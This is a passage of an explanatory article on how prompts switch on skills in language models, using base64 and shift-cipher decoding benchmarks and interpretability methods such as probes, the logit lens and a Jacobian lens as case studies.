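# How task prompts activate specific skills inside language models

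## What does it mean for a prompt to switch on a skill?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. People then use it by typing a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a few worked examples. The same model can translate, do arithmetic, write code or decode a simple cipher, and the prompt largely determines which of these it does. Most research on how this happens is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside such models.

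The string V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8= encodes the question "What is 2 + 3?" in base64, a standard code that turns any data into plain printable characters. A user can ask a model to decode the string, answer the question, or count the string's characters, and the correct replies are "What is 2 + 3?", "5" and "20". The three requests use the same string and differ only in the task prompt, which is the words or examples that specify the operation to perform. A skill is the ability to perform one kind of operation on varied inputs, such as decoding base64 strings in general rather than just this one.

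The string comes from a blog post, *LLMs Understand Base64*, whose author pasted it into chat models with no request. The models often answered the encoded question. Sometimes they replied in base64, refused, or only decoded it. This informal evidence fits the guess that a bare string leaves open what the model should do with it, and a task prompt narrows the options.

### How the two codes work

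Base64 exists because some older systems accept only ordinary text characters. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, specifies the procedure. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that each take up eight binary digits (bits). The encoder takes three bytes at a time, lines up their 24 bits, cuts the row into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a fixed list of 64 characters. For the word "Man":

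| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bytes for M, a, n | 77, 97, 110 |
| The same in bits | 01001101 01100001 01101110 |
| Cut into sixes | 010011 010110 000101 101110 |
| Read as numbers | 19, 22, 5, 46 |
| Looked up in the list | T, W, F, u |

Decoding reverses the steps, turning "TWFu" back into "Man". If the data do not fill the last group of three bytes, the encoder adds zero bits and marks the gap with one or two equals signs. The string above ends in "Mz8=" because only two characters, "3?", remained for the last group.

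Base64 is awkward to decode because a letter has no fixed counterpart. In "Man", which becomes "TWFu", the bits of the "a" end up in W and F. In "Wha", the first three letters of the encoded question, the "a" comes last and its bits end up in the two h's of "V2hh". A decoder therefore has to treat four characters together and keep track of where each group starts.

A shift cipher is simpler. It moves every letter a fixed number of places, k, along the alphabet and wraps round at the end. If a is 0 and z is 25, the rule for decoding is

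plain letter = cipher letter − k, modulo 26,

where "modulo 26" means adding or subtracting 26 until the result lies between 0 and 25. Rot-13 is the case k = 13. A prompt in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how the training of language models shapes their errors, pairs "Stay here!" with its rot-13 version, "Fgnl urer!". The F is letter 5; 5 − 13 is −8, and adding 26 gives 18, which is S. With k = 12 the same rule turns "Fgnl" into "Tubz". So the task prompt has to fix a number as well as an operation, and an error of one in that number ruins every letter. (Whether models cope equally well with every k is a separate matter, and they don't.)

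### What the prompt can change inside the model

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. Because it receives tokens rather than separate characters, counting the twenty characters in the string above is harder than it looks. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 96 layers.

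Every layer adds something to the vector at each token position and removes nothing by default. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and f(l) that of its feed-forward part. The running sum h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it computes nothing itself, but each layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Information that an early layer has put there stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

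Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head weights the contents of that position and all earlier ones, mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. Each layer has many heads running in parallel. The feed-forward part transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

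In a task prompt, the word "decode" sits at one position and the answer appears at another, so the word can influence the answer only through attention heads. Word order also matters, because these heads carry information only from earlier positions to later ones. If "decode" comes before the string, the activity at the string's positions can reflect the request. If it comes after, that activity is the same whether the user wants the string decoded or counted, and the model has to combine the request and the string at later positions.

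A deployed model's weights stay frozen while it generates text (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A prompt can therefore change only the model's activations, the temporary activity that the weights produce as they process the text. Any account of how a prompt switches on a skill has to be an account of those activations.

### Recognising, representing and executing a task

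It helps to separate three stages between the prompt and the answer. First, the model has to recognise which operation the text calls for. Then it has to represent that operation internally, in a form that is still available when the answer is due. This form is called the task representation. Finally, the model has to execute the operation on the input.

These stages can fail separately. A model that replies "5" when asked to decode a string has misidentified the task, though it evidently extracted the string's content. If it instead writes "The decoded text is" followed by the wrong sentence, it has recognised the task but carried it out incorrectly. A failure of representation is harder to detect from the output because it could look like either of these.

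Worked examples make the middle stage easier to picture. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) gave models the pair Germany and Berlin, followed by Japan and a blank, and checked whether the word "Berlin" brought up the token "capital" inside the model. "Capital" does not appear in the prompt and is not the answer, so finding it would suggest that the model had formed something like a name for the task. For one set of sentences labelled positive or negative, the corresponding token, "sentiment", was not very conspicuous. The model might not have identified the task, or it might equally have identified it in a form that matches no single word.

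A transformer may not keep the stages separate. The division is a way to frame questions, and a model could in principle go from recognizing a task to executing it without forming a reusable representation in between.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The prompt activates the decoding skill" can mean at least three things, and the evidence each one needs is quite different.

The weakest claim is that changing the prompt changes the output. Anyone with access to a model can check this by sending the three requests about the base64 string, but the outputs don't show what happens inside the model.

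A stronger claim is that some internal activity accompanies the task. Researchers could train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether the user asked for decoding or counting. The probe would very likely succeed, but that would be weak evidence that the model uses those activations to choose an operation, because "decode" and "count" are different words and would produce different activations either way. Reading activations as words has the same weakness. Rai and colleagues warn that its explanations are correlational, not causal.

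The most important claim is that the activity causes the model to perform the task, and testing it requires interfering with the model while it runs. Rai and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Removing a component's contribution tests whether the behaviour needs it. Restoring that contribution in a run where the behaviour has broken down tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, at least in part. The two tests can give different results. If two components do the same job, either may be enough without being necessary.

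Copying activity between runs can also mislead. Suppose someone copies activity from a run in which the model decodes our string into a run in which it counts the characters of the same string, and the model outputs "What is 2 + 3?". The copied activity clearly had an effect, but it may have carried the decoded text rather than the task of decoding. The experiment bears on a skill only if it copies activity from a run in which the model decodes a different string, and checks whether the model now decodes ours.

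### Does a prompt find a skill or teach one?

Since a prompt doesn't change the weights, one natural view is that the model already had the skill and the prompt only brings it up. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued for this view. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained solved examples, and many took this to mean that it learned the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell replied that a handful of sentence pairs can't teach a model French. They argued that the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights, and that the examples mainly show which task to do and in what format. They called a pattern that brings up an already learned behaviour a "signifier". It might be the word "translate", or a layout with "French:" on one line and "English:" on the next.

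Their evidence was a French-to-English test on two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie, scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On Curie, the bare layout with no examples scored 33.3, against 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding one example to the bare layout lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. On Babbage, the bare layout scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for ten examples, but a prompt announcing a "masterful French translator" reached 26.5. So wording can produce much of the improvement that people had credited to examples. But OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples were higher, at 36.4 and 38.3 for the two model sizes that Reynolds and McDonell took to be equivalent, and they could not rerun that condition. The test also covered only translation, where the argument from prior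 knowledge is about as strong as it gets.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In-context learning is the field's name for doing a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Their illustration is a prompt that runs "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". On their account, each document in the training data has a hidden concept behind it (a short biography, say), and a model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept as it goes. It then does the same with a prompt:

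p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model averages the predictions of all the concepts it has learned, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. If a rival concept makes each example half as probable as the right concept does, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight to about a thousandth of what it was, and the right concept comes to dominate the average. But prompts differ from ordinary text, since biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The central proof shows that the inference still succeeds with enough examples, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove.

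They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It collapsed when the training text came from a single concept, and also when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The latter is what one would expect if prompts only select among concepts the model has already learned. But these were tiny models trained on artificial data, and LSTMs, an older design without attention heads, did better than the transformers. The theory describes what a good predictor would compute, but not which parts of a transformer compute it. More recent work, such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), extends the Bayesian account to large models and to direct edits of their activations.

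The rival view is that models can also learn from the examples in a prompt. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this learning separately from the activation of existing skills, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models. In one condition, they kept natural labels such as "positive" and "negative" but assigned them to the examples at random, so a model could recognize the kind of task but learn nothing from how inputs and labels were paired. In another, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, mostly numbers, which they reassigned for each test, so the model could work out what each symbol stood for only from the examples.

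With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by around ten points after eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples helped much. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they got, while large ones improved steadily as they got more examples. Given 16 examples with these symbols, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well as they had with natural, correct labels. Performance improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

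This is good evidence against the strict view that a prompt can only point at a complete mapping from inputs to answers, because no training text could have contained a correspondence drawn at random for the test. It is weaker evidence that the model learns a new *operation*. Sorting reviews by sentiment is an old skill, and labelling the two groups "0" and "1" may be a small addition to it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be mapping the examples back onto concepts from training, which would make "task learning" an advanced kind of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) kept the distinction between task recognition and task learning, and found that the two abilities compete during training, with worse in-context performance where the competition is stronger. The Bayesian account does not require every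 task to be an old one either. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), cites work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and still generalised to classes of functions absent from their training.

For ciphers, the answer probably depends on what the prompt contains. The prompt "decode this string" doesn't include base64's 64-character list, so a model that decodes the string correctly must already have the list in its weights. *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn it because the web contains a lot of base64 and many tutorials about it, and learning the rule is easier than memorising every instance. (The post wrongly describes the training as filling in masked words, but the argument also holds for predicting the next word.) The rot-13 prompt in *Embers of Autoregression*, by contrast, includes the cipher's name, the rule that each letter moves 13 places,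 the example "Fgnl urer!" with its solution, and an instruction to work step by step. A model that had never seen rot-13 could in principle follow those directions using only the alphabet and some counting, while a model that had learned the cipher well could need only its name. A correct answer alone would not show whether the model had followed the directions or used what it had already learned.

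## Why can a model decode one cipher and fail on a nearly identical one?

Shift ciphers make a clean test of whether a model has one decoding skill or many. Two neighbouring shifts need the same algorithm with a different number in it. Here is the word "Stay" under shifts of 12 and 13:

| Letter | Position | Shift of 12 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 18 | 30 − 26 = 4, E | 31 − 26 = 5, F |
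| t | 19 | 31 − 26 = 5, f | 32 − 26 = 6, g |
| a | 0 | 12, m | 13, n |
| y | 24 | 36 − 26 = 10, k | 37 − 26 = 11, l |

Anyone who can decode "Fgnl" into "Stay" by counting back 13 letters can also decode "Efmk" by counting back 12. A model that had learned the general rule should be about equally good at both, but most of the models researchers tested between 2023 and early 2025 were not.

### GPT-4 and the 25 shifts

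*Embers of Autoregression* reported the effect in 2023 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. For each shift from 1 to 25, the prompt contained the cipher's name, one English sentence with its encoding, and a new message to decode. The 100 messages were ordinary sentences from a news site, and in the main test the model had to answer without writing out steps first.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about 50% in rot-13, but only 2% in rot-2 and less than 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% in rot-13 and none at any other shift. GPT-4 correctly decoded one rot-13 sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was in rot-12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

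The three shifts that worked are also the three most common on the web. Forum users hide spoilers and puzzle answers in rot-13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a first example. In C4, a large collection of web text, rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12. But GPT-4 did worse on rot-13 than on the other two, even though rot-13 is by far the most common. Rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers, and rot-13 mostly on forums. The study therefore suggests that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents than C4 does, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this.

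The errors also differed in kind. GPT-4's rot-13 answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text. Its rot-10 answers were on average 68.4 edits away, and were often familiar text unrelated to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Some rot-2 answers picked up vocabulary from the prompt, so a sentence about a political "decision" became one about "decryption". In these cases GPT-4 seems to have recognised roughly what the prompt asked for, since it produced English sentences, without having a routine that could carry it out.

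### The message matters too

An exact decoder would be equally accurate whatever the message said. *Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-4 on three sets of rot-13 sentences: ordinary English sentences, sentences in which a language model had replaced some words with grammatical but unlikely ones, and those altered sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the ordinary sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones.

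A more pointed test replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one. Both models produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, when the correct plaintext was a question about whether people were building a bridge of their "owl", GPT-4 wrote "own".

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

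The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate plaintext fits the ciphertext, and the second how likely that plaintext is as a piece of English. In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". For a perfect decoder, "own" has no chance of producing "bjy", so the first factor settles the matter. If the model has learned the cipher only approximately, both candidates survive and the commoner word can win. When the model knows almost nothing about the cipher, the second factor takes over, and one gets Hamlet. (The study doesn't claim that GPT-4 computes these two factors, only that its behaviour resembles that of a system that would.)

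Tests on ordinary English overstate how well a model decodes, because part of the score comes from predicting which English sentences are likely.

### Memory, guesswork and noisy steps

When GPT-4 answers directly, its results look a lot like memorisation. But people don't usually decode ciphers in their heads either, so a fairer test might let the model write out its working, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B this way.

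They used single seven-letter strings, each made of exactly two tokens, and sorted them into five bins by how probable an older model, GPT-2, found them. The top bin held words such as "mariner" and "shrines", the bottom bin strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 had to decode 100 strings from each bin at each of the 25 shifts. The prompts came in four versions:

- The standard prompt described the cipher, gave "fgnl" and "stay" as an example, and asked for the answer.
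- A text version also worked through the example letter by letter (f to s, g to t and so on) and asked the model to do likewise.
- A mathematical version supplied the position of each letter in the alphabet and did the subtraction modulo 26.
- A number version dropped the alphabet altogether. The model had to turn 5, 6, 13, 11 into 18, 19, 0, 24, which is "fgnl" to "stay" in disguise.

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. The text version brought its average to 32%, and the number version made it nearly perfect. So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic for a shift cipher at any shift, but still failed on most of the same problems when they were written in letters.

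To find out what the model was doing with letters, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out what the accuracy curve would look like under different ways of decoding:

| Way of decoding | Expected accuracy from shift 1 to shift 25 |
|---|---|
| Exact use of the rule | 100% everywhere |
| Memorised ciphers | A spike at 13, the most common shift |
| Reliance on probable answers | Much higher for real words than for nonsense |
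| Noisy steps, counting backward only | A steady fall from 1 to 25 |
| Noisy steps in the shorter direction | A fall towards 13, then a rise to 25 |

The last row needs some explanation. Going back 25 places in the alphabet is the same as going forward one, so a decoder that takes the shorter direction needs only min(k, 26 − k) moves per letter. Suppose that each one-place move succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. A seven-letter word then comes out right with probability 0.99 raised to the power 7 × min(k, 26 − k). That is 93% for rot-1, 43% for rot-12 and 40% for rot-13, so rot-13 would be the hardest rotation to decode if noise were the only source of difficulty.

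GPT-4's curve combined several of these patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it spiked at 13, where the noisy account predicts the lowest point. It was also much higher for real words than for nonsense. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. A logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer from several quantities at once, found separate and highly statistically significant effects for the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift on the web, the shift k itself, and min(k, 26 − k). The regression reproduced the main trends but not the exact curve, and it used web frequencies from C4 as a stand-in for GPT-4's unknown training data.

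At shifts of 20 to 23, some of the noise in GPT-4's output came from decoding letters with a shift of 26 − k instead of the correct shift, k. The shifts it applied to individual letters clustered around these two values. Rot-20, for example, can be decoded by moving each letter back 20 places or forward 6, but GPT-4 sometimes moved letters back 6.

Shifting a letter back 13 places gives the same result as shifting it forward 13, so confusing the direction does no harm in rot-13. This could partly explain the spike at rot-13, which somewhat complicates the evidence for memorisation. The letter-by-letter working gives a way to check.

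### Wrong steps, right answers

GPT-4's final answers often disagreed with its own working. Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often this happened for rot-4 and rot-13, with 100 strings in each column:

| | Rot-4, real words | Rot-13, real words | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, answer right | 19 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
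| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
| Steps wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 29 | 78 | 65 |

For real words, GPT-4's written steps were right 26 times in rot-4 and only 16 times in rot-13, as noisy counting predicts. But its final answers were right 53 times in rot-4 and 70 times in rot-13. The advantage of rot-13 therefore appeared after the steps, when the model put the answer together. It can't be explained by the model shifting letters in the wrong direction during the steps, which does no harm in rot-13.

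Guessing explains part of the recovery. If the steps spell S, T, A, Z, a model that favours common words may write "STAY", and sometimes it will be right. But guessing should help rot-4 just as much, so it can't explain all of the recovery.

The nonsense strings are more informative here, because a preference for common words can't help the model produce "xcbrouw". On these strings, GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps once in rot-4 and 19 times in rot-13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in rot-13 the model can also go straight from ciphertext to plaintext and weighs that result against its written steps, while in rot-4 it has only the written steps.

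"Memorised" is a slightly misleading word for such a path, because GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have included the rot-13 version of a random string. The model probably learned correspondences between letters, or between short fragments, that carry over to new strings. This is still a skill, but it is a skill at rot-13 rather than at shift ciphers in general.

### Tokens, missing steps or training data?

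Tokenisation may well lower accuracy on all shift ciphers, because ciphertext breaks up into unfamiliar tokens. The near-perfect scores on number sequences also fit the idea that handling letters is a large part of the difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* tested both of its models on spelling 1,000 words that each form a single token, and they spelled 99.8% and 99.9% correctly, but this is weaker evidence about how they handle fragments of ciphertext. Tokenisation is a poor explanation of the differences between shift ciphers, though. Text in rot-12 looks just as odd as text in rot-13, yet GPT-4 failed on rot-12 and often succeeded on rot-13.

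Sometimes a model's errors have little to do with the shift. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The answer is "udnler coptzh". R1 failed in all five attempts, although it could work through the steps correctly. In four of the five, it gave the right letters but swapped two neighbouring ones. Those look like mistakes in copying or assembling the answer, which tokenisation could plausibly cause.

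Missing steps explain more of the failures. GPT-4's average accuracy rose from almost zero to 32% when it wrote out its working, but only if it wrote the actual letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told the model to go through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt, even when the instructions asked the model to think of each letter without writing it down. Mistakes in the worked example hardly mattered. GPT-4 did about as well when the letters in the example were random, or when the prompt described rot-13 but the example used a shift of 14. The model seems to have taken the format from the example and the task from the cipher's name and description.

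Musawi and Lu found a similar dependence on written steps in GPT-4o at the end of 2024. They used 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words. With a simple request that left the format open, GPT-4o listed the letter mappings when decoding but gave only the answer when encoding:

| Task | Text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, with steps | Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
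| Decoding, with steps | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding, without steps | Real words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding, without steps | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The steps greatly narrowed the gap between shift 3 and the others, though they may not account for all of the change, because decoding and encoding are different tasks. For nonsense words the advantage of shift 3 disappeared, but with 25 texts per cell the difference between 28% and 40% is three texts. Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had memorised how common English words look under a shift of 3. This is reasonable, but a general preference for likely English would also favour real words, and their data don't separate the two explanations.

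Unlike tokens or missing steps, a shift's frequency in the training data predicts how well a model decodes it. *Embers of Autoregression* reports a similar pattern in other tasks. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%, and C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. It sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%, and C4 mentions those two orders about equally often. So reversing an order isn't hard in itself. The evidence is correlational, because nobody in these studies trained a model on more rot-12 to see whether the gap closed.

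I think the three explanations account for different things. The sources at least support the view that frequency explains why a model can decode some ciphers directly, and that writing out the steps gives it a slower and less reliable way to decode the rest.

### What later models could and couldn't do

Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for a Python function along with its answer, then ran the code themselves. The code gave the right result at every shift, for both real words and nonsense, while GPT-4o's own answers were often wrong. GPT-4o could also write out a correct table of which letter replaces which and then fail to apply it. At shift 6, its tables were essentially perfect, but its answers on real words were right only 10% of the time. A version of GPT-4o that could run its own code would have had no trouble with any of these ciphers, so the narrowness that the benchmarks measure applies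 to models working without such tools.

Without tools, the gaps between similar codes persisted in stronger models. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, gave models 501 texts in each of nine ciphers, with no worked examples, and asked them to identify the cipher and decode the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 98% of the texts exactly under a shift of 3, 92% in Atbash (which reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z), 96% in Morse code and none in Bacon's cipher. GPT-4o reproduced 66% under the shift, 12% in Atbash, 81% in Morse code and none in Bacon's cipher.

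Morse code and Bacon's cipher both use a fixed table to replace each letter with a short pattern made from two symbols. Maskey and colleagues attribute models' worse performance on Bacon's cipher to its rarity in training data. This is plausible, but Bacon's cipher also replaces each letter with five, producing very long runs of A and B in which a model may lose track of its position. They also claim that models can't generalise to arbitrary character substitutions, but their results aren't enough to establish this.

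Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, made the task harder by not naming the cipher. Each prompt gave three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, and the model had to work out the rule and apply it to a new text, usually well over 100 characters long. An answer counted only if every character was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of 45%, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with 41% and DeepSeek-R1 with 26%. GPT-4o stayed below 10%. The averages hide very uneven profiles:

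| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| Atbash | 75% | 59% | 79% |
| Text written backwards | 64% | 11% | 15% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 7% | 0.4% | 32% |
| Vigenère (the shift changes with a keyword) | 2% | 0.4% | 7% |

This table is hard to reconcile with a single general decoding ability that some models have more of than others. o1 beat Claude at swapping characters back but lost badly to it at reading text backwards, which most people would call the easiest cipher on the list.

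In some of these failures, the model did not recognise which cipher it was given. When Li and colleagues named the algorithm in the prompt, R1's score rose by 32 points, while o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gained 14 and Claude gained only 5. R1 could evidently execute several ciphers that it had failed to recognise from three examples. Claude's remaining errors were more often in finding the key or carrying out the operation.

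The models were also still biased toward likely text. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable plaintexts, Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. Models also replaced words with synonyms, an error that letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. When Musawi and Lu had QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, decode nonsense words, it repeatedly flagged its results as possibly wrong because they weren't English, and ran out of space before giving an answer.

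These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old, so their scores don't show the limits of models in 2026. Longer reasoning and the ability to run code address the weaknesses described above. The preference for likely text may be harder to fix, because it doesn't come from an inability to count.

### Unknown ciphers, and reasoning in known ones

A newer result concerns a different problem, in which the prompt supplies neither the key nor the language. To study how models learn unfamiliar languages from a prompt, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) made artificial ones in *RASHID* by scrambling the alphabets of real languages, swapping vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. To check that models couldn't simply undo the scrambling, they gave GPT-5.1 150 scrambled texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, and asked it to guess the language, work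 out the cipher, decode the text and translate it into English.

GPT-5.1 usually guessed that the hidden language was English, and the text it claimed to have decoded had almost nothing in common with the original. When the prompt included word meanings, the model tended to translate those back into the language it had guessed instead of working on the cipher. Its English translations were then partly right, but only because the prompt had supplied the word meanings.

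The failure on scrambled alphabets is weaker evidence of narrow skills than the gap between rot-12 and rot-13. A scrambled alphabet has vastly more possible keys than a shift cipher, which has 25. Solving it normally takes letter-frequency statistics and a fair amount of text, and these prompts contained little text. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that a model might succeed with suitable training, more specific instructions and enough data.

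A model that can decode a cipher may still reason less accurately in it. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models that could accurately translate ciphered text into English still lost accuracy on problems when they had to write their reasoning in the cipher. Bafna and colleagues cite the same work when they say that models struggle to reason even in well-known ciphers whose rules the prompt explains.

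## How do researchers find the part of a model that carries a skill?

Benchmarks compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can infer from them that GPT-4 had some way of decoding rot-13 that it lacked for rot-12, but not where in the network the difference lies. To find out, they have to work with the model's activations, and most of the methods for this were developed on tasks far simpler than decoding.

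A competent model continues the prompt "The antonym of push is" with "pull". The answer is one short word, so researchers can score it from a single prediction. The task ("antonym") and the input ("push") are separate words, so researchers can change either one and keep the other. By the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction, its activity must carry both the input and the task. A method for finding skills should pick out the activity that carries the task.

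Some methods only read activations, some break them into parts, and some change them to see how the answer changes. The claims these methods support get stronger in roughly that order.

### Probes

Suppose a researcher runs several hundred antonym prompts and several hundred past-tense prompts ("The past tense of push is") through a model, and saves the activation h at "is" in one layer. A linear probe learns weights W and an offset b so that

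ŷ = g(W h + b)

predicts which task each prompt set, where g turns the score into a probability. High accuracy means that the information is there to extract.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, explains that a probe's high accuracy does not mean much on its own. A probe with enough freedom can learn almost any labelling, so researchers also train it on a control task with randomly assigned labels. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 55% on random ones has probably found something in the activations. If it scores 90% on random labels, the 97% is weak evidence. Nonlinear probes make this problem worse because they may compute the property themselves from whatever the activations contain.

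A probe may have learned only to spot a word in the prompt, such as "antonym", "decode" or "count". Researchers can test for this with prompts that express the task differently, such as "hot: cold, big: small, push:" for antonyms. If the probe still detects the task, it has found something more general than a particular word.

But later layers may never use what the probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by deleting the probe's direction w from the activation,

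h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and checking whether the model still answers "pull". If it fails, the deleted information probably mattered, though the deletion may have damaged other concepts that lie close to w. If it succeeds, the model may simply hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and testing these by other means.

### The logit lens

A probe can detect only the property that the researcher chose in advance. The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the calculation that GPT-2 uses to turn its last layer into a prediction and applied it to the layers before:

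softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here "norm" rescales the activation as the model would before its output. The matrix W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, measures how well its row matches the activation. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "pull" and "push" were the only two tokens, with logits of 5 and 3, they would get 88% and 12%.

Treating a middle layer as the last layer often gives sensible results in GPT-2, though this isn't guaranteed. It probably works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep the same directions meaningful throughout. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses of the right general kind, and later layers refined them. For example, after "model with 175", one intermediate guess was "million". On the antonym prompt, researchers might hope to see "opposite" in the middle layers and "pull" near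 the end. They can also read the output of a single attention head this way, which is how they find lexical task heads, whose output names the task.

A word's absence from the logit lens readout is weak evidence that the model has no information about it. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the lens showed the second "plasma" as a prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the word to copy it, in a form that the lens did not display. As nostalgebraist warns, the lens reveals only part of what is in the activations.

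*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work that found the logit lens biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers, and useless on the models BLOOM and OPT. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. But on the antonym prompt, this training rewards the tuned lens for producing "pull" as early as it can, even at a layer where the model is still representing "opposite".

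### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 a group at Anthropic proposed a different correction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

Each layer has its own J, a square table of numbers. The entry in row p and column q is how much the p-th number of the final vector changes when the q-th number of h changes slightly. Multiplying h by J therefore estimates h's effect on the final layer. The logit lens is the special case in which multiplying by J leaves h unchanged.

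A single prompt would give a misleading J. On "The antonym of push is", strengthening the activity that stands for "push" would presumably make "pull" more likely, because the prompt asks for an opposite. In most other texts the same activity would favour "push" itself. To get at the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

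They used a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text. Including the later positions t′ lets the lens pick up words that the model could use later but isn't about to output.

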